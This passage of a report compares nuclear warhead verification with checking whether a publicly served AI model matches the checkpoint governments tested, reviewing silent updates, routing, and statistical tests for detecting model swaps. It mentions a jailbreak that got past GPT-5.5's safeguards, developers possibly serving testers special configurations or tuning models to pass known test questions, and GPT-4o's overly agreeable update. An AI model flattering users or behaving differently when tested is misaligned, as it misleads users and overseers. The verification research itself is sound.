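The usual proposal is to let inspectors pick the reference, sometimes called the "golden warhead", at random from missiles on active duty. Inspectors might still suspect that the host had planted a dummy there. A panel at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, suggested an answer in Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*. Inspectors could choose several warheads from a large missile field and test whether they all match. To pass that test with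 dummies, the host would have to put identical ones on much of its deployed force, largely disarming itself. Inspectors then need an unbroken chain of custody over the reference item, or they can no longer be sure it is genuine.

### A device that both sides must trust

With either method, the inspector must not see the measurement itself. The standard solution is an information barrier, equipment that takes the measurement, analyses it internally and shows only a green light for yes or a red light for no.

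The two sides need opposite assurances about this box. The host has to be sure that it leaks nothing, for example through a faint radio signal or a pattern in its lights. Specialists call establishing this "certification". The inspector needs what they call "authentication", which means establishing that the green light reflects a real measurement and that nobody has hidden a switch in the hardware or software that turns it on for a dummy. Each side would like to supply the box, take it apart whenever it wants and be the last to handle it before the inspection, but they can't both do this. Once the box has measured a real warhead, it may hold secrets, so the host will not let the inspector take it home.

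Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, find that most projects end up assuming that the host will supply the equipment, which makes certification easy and authentication extremely difficult. They sketch the reverse arrangement, in which the inspector brings a box that can output a single yes or no, and the host operates it inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals. The host commits to the answer, so it can't change it later, but doesn't reveal it yet. The host then keeps the box permanently and can run any test on it, including destructive ones. It releases the answer only once it is satisfied that the box worked as agreed. Even so, a dishonest inspector could have built the box to answer a different question from the one agreed, and a long series of such answers could together reveal a secret.

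Another remedy is to make many identical devices and choose among them at random. Suppose the host supplies ten boxes, one of them rigged. The inspector picks one to use and takes the other nine away to dismantle. There is a nine in ten chance that the rigged box is among those nine, in which case the inspector finds it, provided that dismantling reveals the tampering. If the host rigs two or more, the inspector always takes away at least one of them. Buyers can apply the same idea to components. Yan and Glaser describe an American measuring system from 2005 to 2008 whose designers bought ordinary commercial parts without suppliers knowing what they were for, then selected among them at random. Random choice gives less protection against a flaw common to every unit, such as a software trapdoor hidden too well for anyone to find.

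### What two projects found

The Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002, was the longest attempt to build a barrier that rivals would accept. The three wanted IAEA inspectors to be able to confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons was not put back into weapons, without learning anything about the weapons themselves. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a summary for an IAEA symposium, reports 98 joint events in those six years.

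The result was the AVNG design. An operator would place the container inside a large closed box, out of the inspectors' sight. One instrument would read the gamma rays to identify the plutonium and its grade, and another would count neutrons to estimate the mass. A green or red light would show the answer to each question. In secure mode, the system would shut down if anyone opened it.

The three parties took longer to settle who should supply the equipment than what it should measure. Mayhew explains that if the agency supplied it, the Americans and Russians would test it using undisclosed methods, and might reject it without giving a reason or never return it. If they accepted it, the agency would have to make sure that they had not altered it during the tests. The parties concluded that they would have to design, build, test and repeatedly authenticate the equipment together. They had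 not finished when the American and Russian governments declared the study complete in 2002.

Scientists from the two countries carried on without the agency. In June 2009 they demonstrated a working AVNG at Sarov, a Russian nuclear weapons centre, using several kilograms of reference plutonium. Russian security officials were satisfied with it, which showed that a host could accept such a barrier. Satisfying the inspector is harder, and the agency, as the intended inspector, would still have had to authenticate the equipment for itself. Russia had meanwhile decided that its new plutonium store at Mayak would hold only material already converted into unclassified shapes, so the store did not need the barrier.

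Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first of its kind between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. Norway could not legally learn anything about warhead design, so the partners built their barrier together using only information both were allowed to have. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a light, battery-powered unit made of standard electronic parts that checked whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above an agreed threshold. The team wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in assembly code, which is close to the machine's own instructions, to see which version an inspector could authenticate more easily. In 2012 they tried the unit on samples of several hundred grams of plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. They then modified it to make it more accurate and tested the new method on standard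 samples in 2014.

The two governments still called the unit a research tool and said that using it in a real inspection would be challenging. An exercise they held in December 2010 shows why. Norwegian officials played inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site under managed access, in which the host limits where inspectors can go and what they can see. The hosts would not discuss how the warhead containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals or radiation detector would work on them. The inspectors also knew too little about the building to be sure that the host couldn't fake the measurement there. They left without a workable inspection plan, although both countries wanted the exercise to succeed.

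### Hiding the measurement from the device itself

In 2014 Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a way around the barrier in the journal *Nature*. They reasoned that if the equipment never records the secret, nobody needs to trust the equipment to protect it. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographers invented in the 1980s to convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

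The method is a template check that uses a beam of neutrons much as a hospital uses X-rays. Neutrons pass through the object and strike an array of detectors behind it. Fewer pass through the dense parts, so the pattern of counts is a picture of the inside, which the inspector must not see. The host therefore loads each detector in advance with the number that would bring the count expected from a genuine item up to a fixed total.

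Suppose both sides agree on a total of 1,000, and a genuine warhead would add 400 counts to a particular detector. The host exposes that detector to neutrons beforehand until it holds 600, so it reads 1,000 after the inspection. A thinner part of the warhead lets more neutrons through and would add 700 counts to the detector behind it, so the host preloads that one with 300, and it also ends at 1,000. If the item is genuine, every detector gives the same reading, and the picture is blank. The inspector could have predicted that reading before the inspection, so it contains no information about the design. If a substitute adds only 300 counts to the first detector, that detector reads 900 instead of 1,000.

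Neutron counts vary by chance. A total that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so a genuine item would give a reading of 900 or lower less than once in a thousand tries. The variation must also reveal nothing about the item. If the host could set the preload to exactly 600 every time, all the variation would come from the item's 400 counts and would be about 20. An inspector who repeated the measurement enough times could then square 20 to get 400. Because the host also makes the preload with neutrons, the preload varies too, and the total varies exactly as it would with no object in the beam.

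So far nothing stops the host from preparing a preload to suit the fake. A host with a substitute that adds 300 would simply preload 700. The inspector's defence is to decide, after the host has prepared everything, which preload goes with which item. The host brings the reference warhead and the item under inspection, along with two sets of detectors that it says are identical, and the inspector assigns them by tossing a coin. With a dishonest host, the possible readings are these:

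| | Genuine reference (adds 400) | Substitute (adds 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector preloaded with 600 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Detector preloaded with 700 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

If the coin puts the 600 with the reference and the 700 with the substitute, both detectors read 1,000 and the host passes. If it falls the other way, they read 1,100 and 900, and the inspector catches the host. Preloading both detectors with 600 would be worse for the host, because the substitute's detector would read 900 every time. The host therefore has at best a one in two chance of passing each round. With new preloads and a new toss each time, its chance of passing all ten rounds is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so the inspector catches it 99.9 percent of the time. An honest host passes every round, apart from chance variation in the counts.

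Testing many items together takes fewer rounds. Philippe and colleagues, in their 2015 paper on protocols, consider 25 items and one reference, with 26 preloads that the inspector assigns at random. A host with one fake needs its one special preload to land on that fake, so the inspector catches the host 96 percent of the time in a single round. The odds are the same if all 25 items are fakes, because the host then needs its one honest preload to land on the reference.

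The Sandia panel studied the protocol soon after it appeared and thought that the inspector's late choice was its most valuable part and could strengthen other kinds of inspection. It was less convinced that the method revealed nothing. A blank picture is safe, but any failed test exposes part of the preload, even when the host is honest. If the neutron source never switched on, the detector in the example would still read 600, and the inspector could work out the 400. A slight misalignment would reveal the edges of components. The panel suggested pooling the detectors before counting so that nobody could tell which position each had come from, though it was unsure whether even the spread of the counts might reveal something.

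A computer can repeat a cryptographic challenge many times in seconds, but each neutron measurement of a warhead could take from tens of minutes to hours, and the panel doubted that anyone would do many more than a few dozen per object. The panel also stressed that a match proves only that the items are alike. Without a trusted reference among them, they could all be empty containers.

### The 2016 demonstration

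*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a small version built at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. An arrangement of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood stood in for a warhead. The seven detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet in the right way makes it boil into a bubble large enough to photograph and count. The tubes contain no electronics that the host could rig or the inspector could tap. In the proposed inspection procedure, the inspector picks the detectors from a larger batch and can take the rest home to check.

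The team tested one arrangement identical to the reference and four altered ones, exposing each ten times for a total of about 1,200 bubbles per detector. The identical arrangement gave a flat reading, varying no more than chance would produce. Three of the altered ones differed from the reference beyond reasonable doubt: one with the pattern reversed from left to right, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. In the fourth, the team had replaced one steel cube with an aluminium one. A genuine item would deviate that much about 1.3 percent of the time, so an inspector would have caught the substitution with an agreed threshold of 5 percent but not with one of 1 percent. For differences this small, which are the kind a careful cheat would choose, the paper recommends a tighter criterion or repeated tests.

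The experiment showed that the blank picture works in practice, but it used no uranium or plutonium and only one viewing angle and one neutron energy. Princeton University (2016) listed open questions, including how to confirm the reference warhead, how the inspector could trust preloads made in private, and whether anyone could safely fire neutrons at a real weapon.

Other physicists have since tried variants. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, the host puts a secret filter in the beam, and the inspector sees only the combined effect of filter and object. The inspector can work out an upper limit on how much plutonium the object contains, but a filter containing a kilogram or two of plutonium makes that limit too loose to be useful.

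No treaty has yet used any of these methods on warheads. Past agreements counted missiles and bombers instead. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes a workshop where warhead verification was still a subject for a tabletop exercise.

### From warheads to models

The parts of a template check have rough counterparts in an access agreement. The template is the checkpoint the government tested, the item under inspection is the model that serves the public, and the measuring device is a sealed chip that can sign a statement identifying its loaded weights without revealing them.

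In some ways the comparison is easier with a model than with a warhead. Comparing hashes involves no chance variation and needs no repeated rounds. The government also doesn't need a golden warhead to check whether the public is getting the model it tested, because the tested checkpoint is the right reference even if the developer has a stronger model elsewhere.

The comparison is weaker for AI models because they aren't confined to one place. A warhead that passes inspection can be sealed in a container and stay there, but a developer runs copies of a model on thousands of chips. It could load the matching weights for a check and different ones an hour later, or use different ones in another building. The measuring device is also harder to trust. Neutrons pass through whatever is in the container, and the host can't change how they behave. A chip processes data its operator supplies, using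 hardware and software that somebody designed, so the inspector has to worry about hidden trapdoors, as with an information barrier. The chip would normally come from a third company, which helps only if the government and the developer both trust that company.

Deciding how closely two objects must match is also harder for models than for warheads. Two warheads built from the same blueprint differ slightly, and the parties to a treaty could agree how large a difference in neutron counts to ignore. A model tested without its trained refusals will not exactly match the released version, so inspectors would have to decide which differences to allow. No comparably simple rule connects the size of a change in the weights to a change in what the model can do.

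## Is the tested model the one people use?

A model can change between a government's test and its public release, and keep changing after that, without anyone trying to mislead the testers. Developers train it further, make it cheaper to run, adjust its filters and sell it in several versions. A mismatch between the tested model and the released one therefore doesn't prove cheating, and a developer who does cheat can blame the mismatch on these routine changes.

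### Ordinary reasons for a mismatch

Testers need a model before launch, so they often get an early checkpoint while the developer continues training. The released model can differ greatly from the one tested. AISI had already published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview when it received a newer checkpoint under the same name. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI noted that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what the most capable models can do.

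Training can also continue after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and users noticed that it had become unusually agreeable. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026), OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and rolled it back within four days. Because the model's name stayed the same throughout, users couldn't tell which version they were talking to, and researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

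*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) collects several other changes that involve no new training. A company can compress a model by storing each weight with less numerical precision, which saves money but may alter the answers. Together AI, which rents out access to other companies' models, states the precision it uses for one of OpenAI's open models, while its competitor Groq serves the same weights without stating the precision. Microsoft's Azure cloud service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service for programmers does not. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the name deepseek-chat for ten successive documented releases over nineteen months.

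The tested model may also differ from the one people use because a single product can route requests to several models. ChatGPT users whose requests trigger the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol can retry them on a less capable model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model.) None of the providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined tells programmers in its responses how it routed their requests.

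More computing power can change a model's results even when the weights are identical. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that lets it use more computing power in parallel on each question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the practical, mostly unwritten knowledge that someone would need to make a biological weapon. GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' baseline of 80 percent, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored just above it, at 81.67 percent. On biochemistry questions, GPT-5.5 scored 32 percent and Pro scored 39 percent. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as a good guide to the Pro version, but tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could change the risk. AISI found a similar effect in its attack simulations, where models were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write).

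Finally, different customers get different versions. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals a less restricted GPT-5.5, and it restricts sexual and gory content more for ChatGPT users it believes are under 18. OpenAI says it also trained GPT-6 Astra so that it could adjust the model for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. People therefore use several configurations, and a government has to decide which to compare with the one it tested.

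### Special versions and deliberate deception

A developer can also pick a special version for a test. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high rank on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. But Meta had earned that rank with an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that it did not release. Meta's announcement mentioned the difference in small print, but people still attributed the score to the released model. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer. They then added the released version, which ranked far lower.

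A developer that meant to deceive a government could hand over a weaker checkpoint under the final model's name, or recognise the testers' accounts and serve them a different configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler method, in which the developer changes the model after the test and tunes the new version to answer the testers' likely questions just as the old one did. Repeating the test would not reveal the change. The developer would have to know or guess the questions, which is easier when testers rely on public benchmarks.

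### What testers received in 2026

OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026. CAISI and AISI had each received what OpenAI calls a "representative launch checkpoint", along with a second checkpoint that refused less often. OpenAI does not explain in the card how closely the representative checkpoint matched the released model, and it gives no hash that would show whether the two are identical. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, worked on two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April. OpenAI acknowledges that these "differ slightly from the deployed model" and reports that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released one. Repeating the tests is sensible, but it would happen after the public already has the model.

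The bigger gap was that AISI could not confirm that the final safeguards worked. Its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got past its safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it gave AISI prevented the institute from testing the final ones. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this, but added that the safeguards may well be sound. Nothing suggests bad faith, but AISI learned no more about the final safeguards than if OpenAI had refused to let it test them.

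The published results for GPT-5.5 also show how hard it is to interpret a difference between test results afterwards. In OpenAI's card, the model completed AISI's corporate-network attack in 1 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, luck could easily account for the gap, but so could a different checkpoint or a larger computing budget. Neither publication gives a reason, so readers can't tell which it was. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI itself has cautioned that its results do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get.

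Testers usually have little time. The fullest public list is by miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, who compiled it with an AI model's help and spot-checked the entries. It covers only tests whose length somebody disclosed, so it may not be typical:

| Model | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | About a week, including at least two or three days of attacks on the model |
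| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | About a week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second two days later. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

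More time for testing usually means testing an earlier checkpoint. If a developer keeps training until a week before launch, testers can have the final weights for a week or earlier weights for a month. The White House has reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible, which prioritises testing a model similar to the released one over testing for longer. A developer could allow a long test of the final weights by freezing them and delaying the launch. The June executive order gives American testers at most 30 days, or roughly 20 business days, which is about the minimum the European code recommends.

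A staged launch leaves more time for changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) accompanied a 26 June release limited to trusted partners at the government's request, and OpenAI published a new card on 9 July. A government that had tested the model before the preview would need to know what OpenAI changed in those two weeks. In the July card, OpenAI also warns that its scores for older models may differ from those published at launch, because it is "continually iterating on our models" and the scores come from recent snapshots.

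### Linking a test result to a running model

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the model a company is serving. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions, such as whether a customer can fix an exact version and whether the company announces changes in behaviour. They also scored seven hosting services on four further questions. One person did the scoring using public documents and ordinary customer access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. When every company scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

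The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. Six of the seven hosts met three of their four criteria. Seven of the nine companies publish numerical safety results, but none lets an outsider trace a response from its model back to the evaluation of that exact version. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while programmers request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not match those versions to the names it uses. Anthropic came closest by stating that it had evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards.

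Contract terms may prevent customers from checking for themselves. Six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Cohere, which had the second-highest score for disclosure, bans it outright.

The scorecard measures what companies disclose to the public, so a low score is not evidence that a company swapped versions. CAISI or AISI may learn privately which version they have, but what a developer tells them is still only a declaration. The study also gives evidence that a better link is technically possible, because Replicate, one of the hosts, already identifies every version by a hash of its contents. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that matches the hash, a problem that hardware attestation is meant to solve.

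Some of OpenAI's responses to programmers include a field, "system_fingerprint", that is more detailed than a version name. The company describes it as identifying the configuration that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether anyone could use it to confirm that a model had stayed the same. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names in batches of 100 requests. They used the same account and settings each time, with random variation kept to a minimum, so any change in the field had to come from OpenAI's side. They collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each name.

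| Model name | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

The names with dates are supposed to stay fixed, but even the steadiest of them produced 37 fingerprints. The chance that two random responses share a fingerprint can't be higher than the share of responses with the most common one. So for every name in the table, a tester who compared one fingerprint from before launch with one from after would find a mismatch more than 80 percent of the time.

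This doesn't show that OpenAI kept changing the weights, because a new value might mean only that a different kind of server answered. OpenAI has not documented exactly what the field covers. The field does carry some information about the model. Of gpt-4o's 137 fingerprints, 121 also appeared with the August 2024 version, which OpenAI says the name pointed to, and none appeared with the other two dated versions. But the field changes far too often to be a useful warning that the model has changed. OpenAI now marks it as deprecated and has left it out of its newer programming interface.

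Watching a model's behaviour instead can't always show whether the system has changed. In a small manual check, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper suggests that the infrastructure had silently changed, but models often answer the same question differently, and a single failure doesn't show which explanation is right.

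Suppose a government reports that a model refuses to help with ransomware. It is claiming that the configuration its testers examined refused, and that people who use the model under that name are getting the same configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim *bound* if the name leads to the same configuration at all the times, in all the places and for all the users that the claim is meant to cover, and *unbound* otherwise. An unbound claim may still be true, but nobody can check it later, because a test that gives a different result might mean that the first testers were wrong, that the second testers used another method, or that the model had changed.

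Regulators also struggle to identify which version of a model was involved when something goes wrong. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings and American state attorneys general demanded a correction, but according to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

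### When does a change call for a new test?

Even with a perfect record of changes, a government would still have to decide which ones matter. Systems administrators call it "configuration drift" when a running system moves away from its approved setup through many small changes, none of which seems important enough to review. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list it among the things that auditors of AI companies should monitor continuously and automatically. They warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and that it lapse or go back for review when one of those conditions changes materially. They concede that there is no consensus on how big a change should trigger a new review.

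Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with a different consequence:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores move past a threshold, refusals change significantly, or a dangerous ability appears for the first time | Have the model fully evaluated again |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the model's documentation |
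| Component | The developer changes a system prompt, filter, router, tool or computing budget | Log and disclose the change within a set time |

They leave the thresholds open, and those will be the hardest part to negotiate. The capability trigger is also circular, since somebody has to test the model to learn whether it needs testing. A short screening test after every update could solve this, but if the developer runs the screening, the government again has to trust the developer's word. Abraham and Bucknall add that developers may tune their models to the rule's fixed set of questions. Changing the questions or keeping some of them secret would reduce that risk but not remove it.

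The drift trigger could use a simple measure from *RADE* (2026), the share of test requests for which the response changes category between the old version and the new one, for instance from an answer to a refusal. If 12 of 1,000 requests change category, the drift is 1.2 percent. This measure detects changes that a comparison of refusal rates would miss, because ten new refusals and ten new answers leave the refusal rate unchanged but count as twenty changes here. It can't detect changes within a category, however. If a model used to give a vague answer about a software flaw and now gives a working attack, both responses count as answers, so testers would also have to score the answers.

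The component trigger is the easiest to verify because a developer's records can show whether it has altered a filter, as New START's notifications showed missile movements. But without a minimum size of change, the trigger would overwhelm the government with trivial notices.

A government could reduce retesting by asking which of its findings a change affects. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update reopens only the evidence that depends on what changed, and that the amount of retesting should reflect the stakes and how opaque the change is. A finding about what a model can do goes out of date when the developer trains it further, gives it new tools or raises its computing budget, but not when the developer adds a stricter filter. A finding about safeguards goes out of date more easily, because a new filter, system prompt or routing rule can overturn it immediately.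 When OpenAI reworked GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's jailbreak, the institute's measurements of the model's hacking skill still held, but its safeguard test applied to a configuration OpenAI had already replaced.

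## Can outside queries reveal that a model was swapped or changed?

A government can check for changes without waiting for the developer to report them. It can send the public service the same questions its testers sent the model before release, then compare the answers. One answer isn't enough, because a language model can answer the same question in many ways. But models differ in how often they use particular words, so a few hundred answers may be enough to show whether two sets came from the same source. Statisticians call this comparison a two-sample test.

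Such a test can raise a false alarm about a model that hasn't changed, or miss one that has. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, often 5 or 1 percent. The test's power is its chance of flagging a model that is different. Testers would also need earlier answers from the planned launch configuration, because a version with its safeguards off will answer some questions differently.

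### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the test that most later work starts from. The test is meant for customers who rent an open model, such as Meta's Llama, from a hosting company and want to know whether they are getting the weights Meta published.

They asked the model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, each 100 characters long, for up to 50 tokens. They collected an average of ten continuations per snippet from the reference model and ten from the service, or 250 from each. Then they compared pairs of continuations of the same snippet and counted the positions where both had the same token.

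Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of the 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If both sources are the same model, a reference answer and a service answer should also match at about 12 positions. If they match at only 9, the distance between the sources is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, whereas it would be close to zero for identical models.

Even identical models can produce answers that are a small distance apart by chance. To estimate how large that distance can be, a tester can pool all 500 answers, split them at random into two groups of 250 and recalculate the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the original distance, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

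In simulations with known changes, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against compressed models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker when the only change was storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32. A harder version, which compared characters instead of tokens, detected every complete swap among 13 models except some within the Llama family, and it distinguished the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 only 75 percent of the time. Extra training on computer code also changed the Wikipedia continuations enough for the test to detect, so a tester may not need to guess which subject a developer has trained the model on.

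Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024 (an endpoint is one model as one company offers it). Eleven differed from Meta's weights. The test had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, so fewer than one would be expected to be flagged by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The version of Llama 3 8B offered by the search company Perplexity was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The distance doesn't show whether the cause was compression, a software error or another model.

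### Why honest services vary

Some variation in a model's answers is deliberate. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token, which should produce the same answer every time.

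A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers sent a large model the same prompt 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. The cause is rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits of each number. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. A model performs billions of such additions, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many other requests the chip is handling in the same batch. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and this changes the rest of the answer.

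A host may also openly compress a model, which changes all the probabilities slightly and so has a larger effect than the order of the additions.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial services with the researchers' own copies of two small open models, using 100 questions with random sampling turned off. The outputs never matched exactly. Requiring identical answers would therefore wrongly flag honest providers, but a tolerance wide enough to cover all the differences that hardware and batching can cause would miss real model changes that affect outputs by about the same amount.

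### Smaller changes and partial swaps

Cai and colleagues also tried the Gao test on harder cases. Against compressed versions of smaller models, its power stayed below 20 percent and was usually close to 5 percent, which was also its false-alarm rate. It did better on larger models, but its power again fell to about 5 percent when the provider used the compressed version for only 20 percent of the answers. A median power of 77.4 percent across several kinds of change can include cases as weak as these.

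Some services report the probabilities behind each token, which give a tester much more information than the token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the average probabilities over repeated requests. They tested this on 290 altered versions of five small models. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that an altered model looks more suspicious than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915 and the Gao test 0.670. A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with their method and $146 with the Gao test. But only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reported the probabilities.

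They also monitored real services for more than four months and found no change at any of 19 OpenAI endpoints. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded the system identifier a few months later and found that it changed constantly. This suggests that the identifier mostly tracks servers rather than weights, although the two studies cover different periods.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, presents a method that needs only the model's text output. It looks for prompts where two tokens are tied as the most likely next token. At temperature zero, rounding decides between them, and repeated requests produce both. A slight change in the weights breaks the tie, so only one of the tokens still appears. In laboratory tests, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at about $2.20 a year, while the next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same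 price.

False alarms become less likely as the tester sends more requests. If two tokens are equally likely and the tester raises an alarm whenever one is missing, three requests to an unchanged model will produce a false alarm 2 × (1/2)^3 = 25 percent of the time. Ten requests reduce this to 0.2 percent but cost more than three times as much. The researchers sent three requests for each of five prompts and averaged the results, so that no single prompt determined the outcome.

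Tests of 53 commercial endpoints over 23 days revealed eight lasting changes, one of which matched a host's public notice that it had replaced the model. The method failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token the model produces. This limits the method's use on the most capable models, since their developers often hide the reasoning too.

Both methods can detect a single step of extra training, but neither can distinguish a new model from a new server. A government that treated every alert as a violation would end up investigating routine server maintenance. The methods are more useful as an inexpensive way to decide when to run a fuller test, as the 2025 paper proposes.

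### Services that are allowed to change

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tries to detect when a model has been replaced while ignoring changes to its settings. Its test flagged 78 percent of real swaps and only 8 percent of small temperature changes, but also 61 percent of changes in how much reasoning the same model did. A customer might consider the reasoning flags false alarms, but a government might not, because more reasoning can make a model more capable.

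*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in coding agents, which are models that read, edit and run software for a user. The provider of such a service controls the system prompt and many settings, and may legitimately change them. The researchers ran one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, honestly in nine permitted configurations. Each of the six existing tests wrongly flagged the service in at least one of them. Three tests, including Gao's, did so every time the model's reasoning was turned off.

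The CertClaim method starts with a list of permitted configurations. The tester runs coding tasks on the genuine model in each configuration and records several kinds of evidence, such as the order in which the agent works, how many calls it makes and how it answers separate probe questions. The tester then gives similar tasks to the service and compares the results with those from each configuration. The service fails only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. Requiring a single match prevents a substitute from passing by resembling one permitted configuration in its workflow and another in its answers.

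Lu and colleagues tried the tests in up to 18 settings, covering eight claimed models and 44 models in all:

| Test | What it compares | Settings where false alarms were consistent with a 5% limit | Swaps caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Continuations of Wikipedia text | 1 of 18 | 11.1% |
| RUT | Rank of each answer among samples from the claimed weights | 0 of 13 | 2.9% |
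| LLMmap | Answers to a few specially written questions | 11 of 18 | 32.2% |
| KBF | Repeated mistakes at the edge of the model's knowledge | 12 of 18 | 63.6% |
| AgentProv | Choices between equivalent tools | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| CertClaim | Several kinds of evidence, in every permitted configuration | 18 of 18 | 97.0% |

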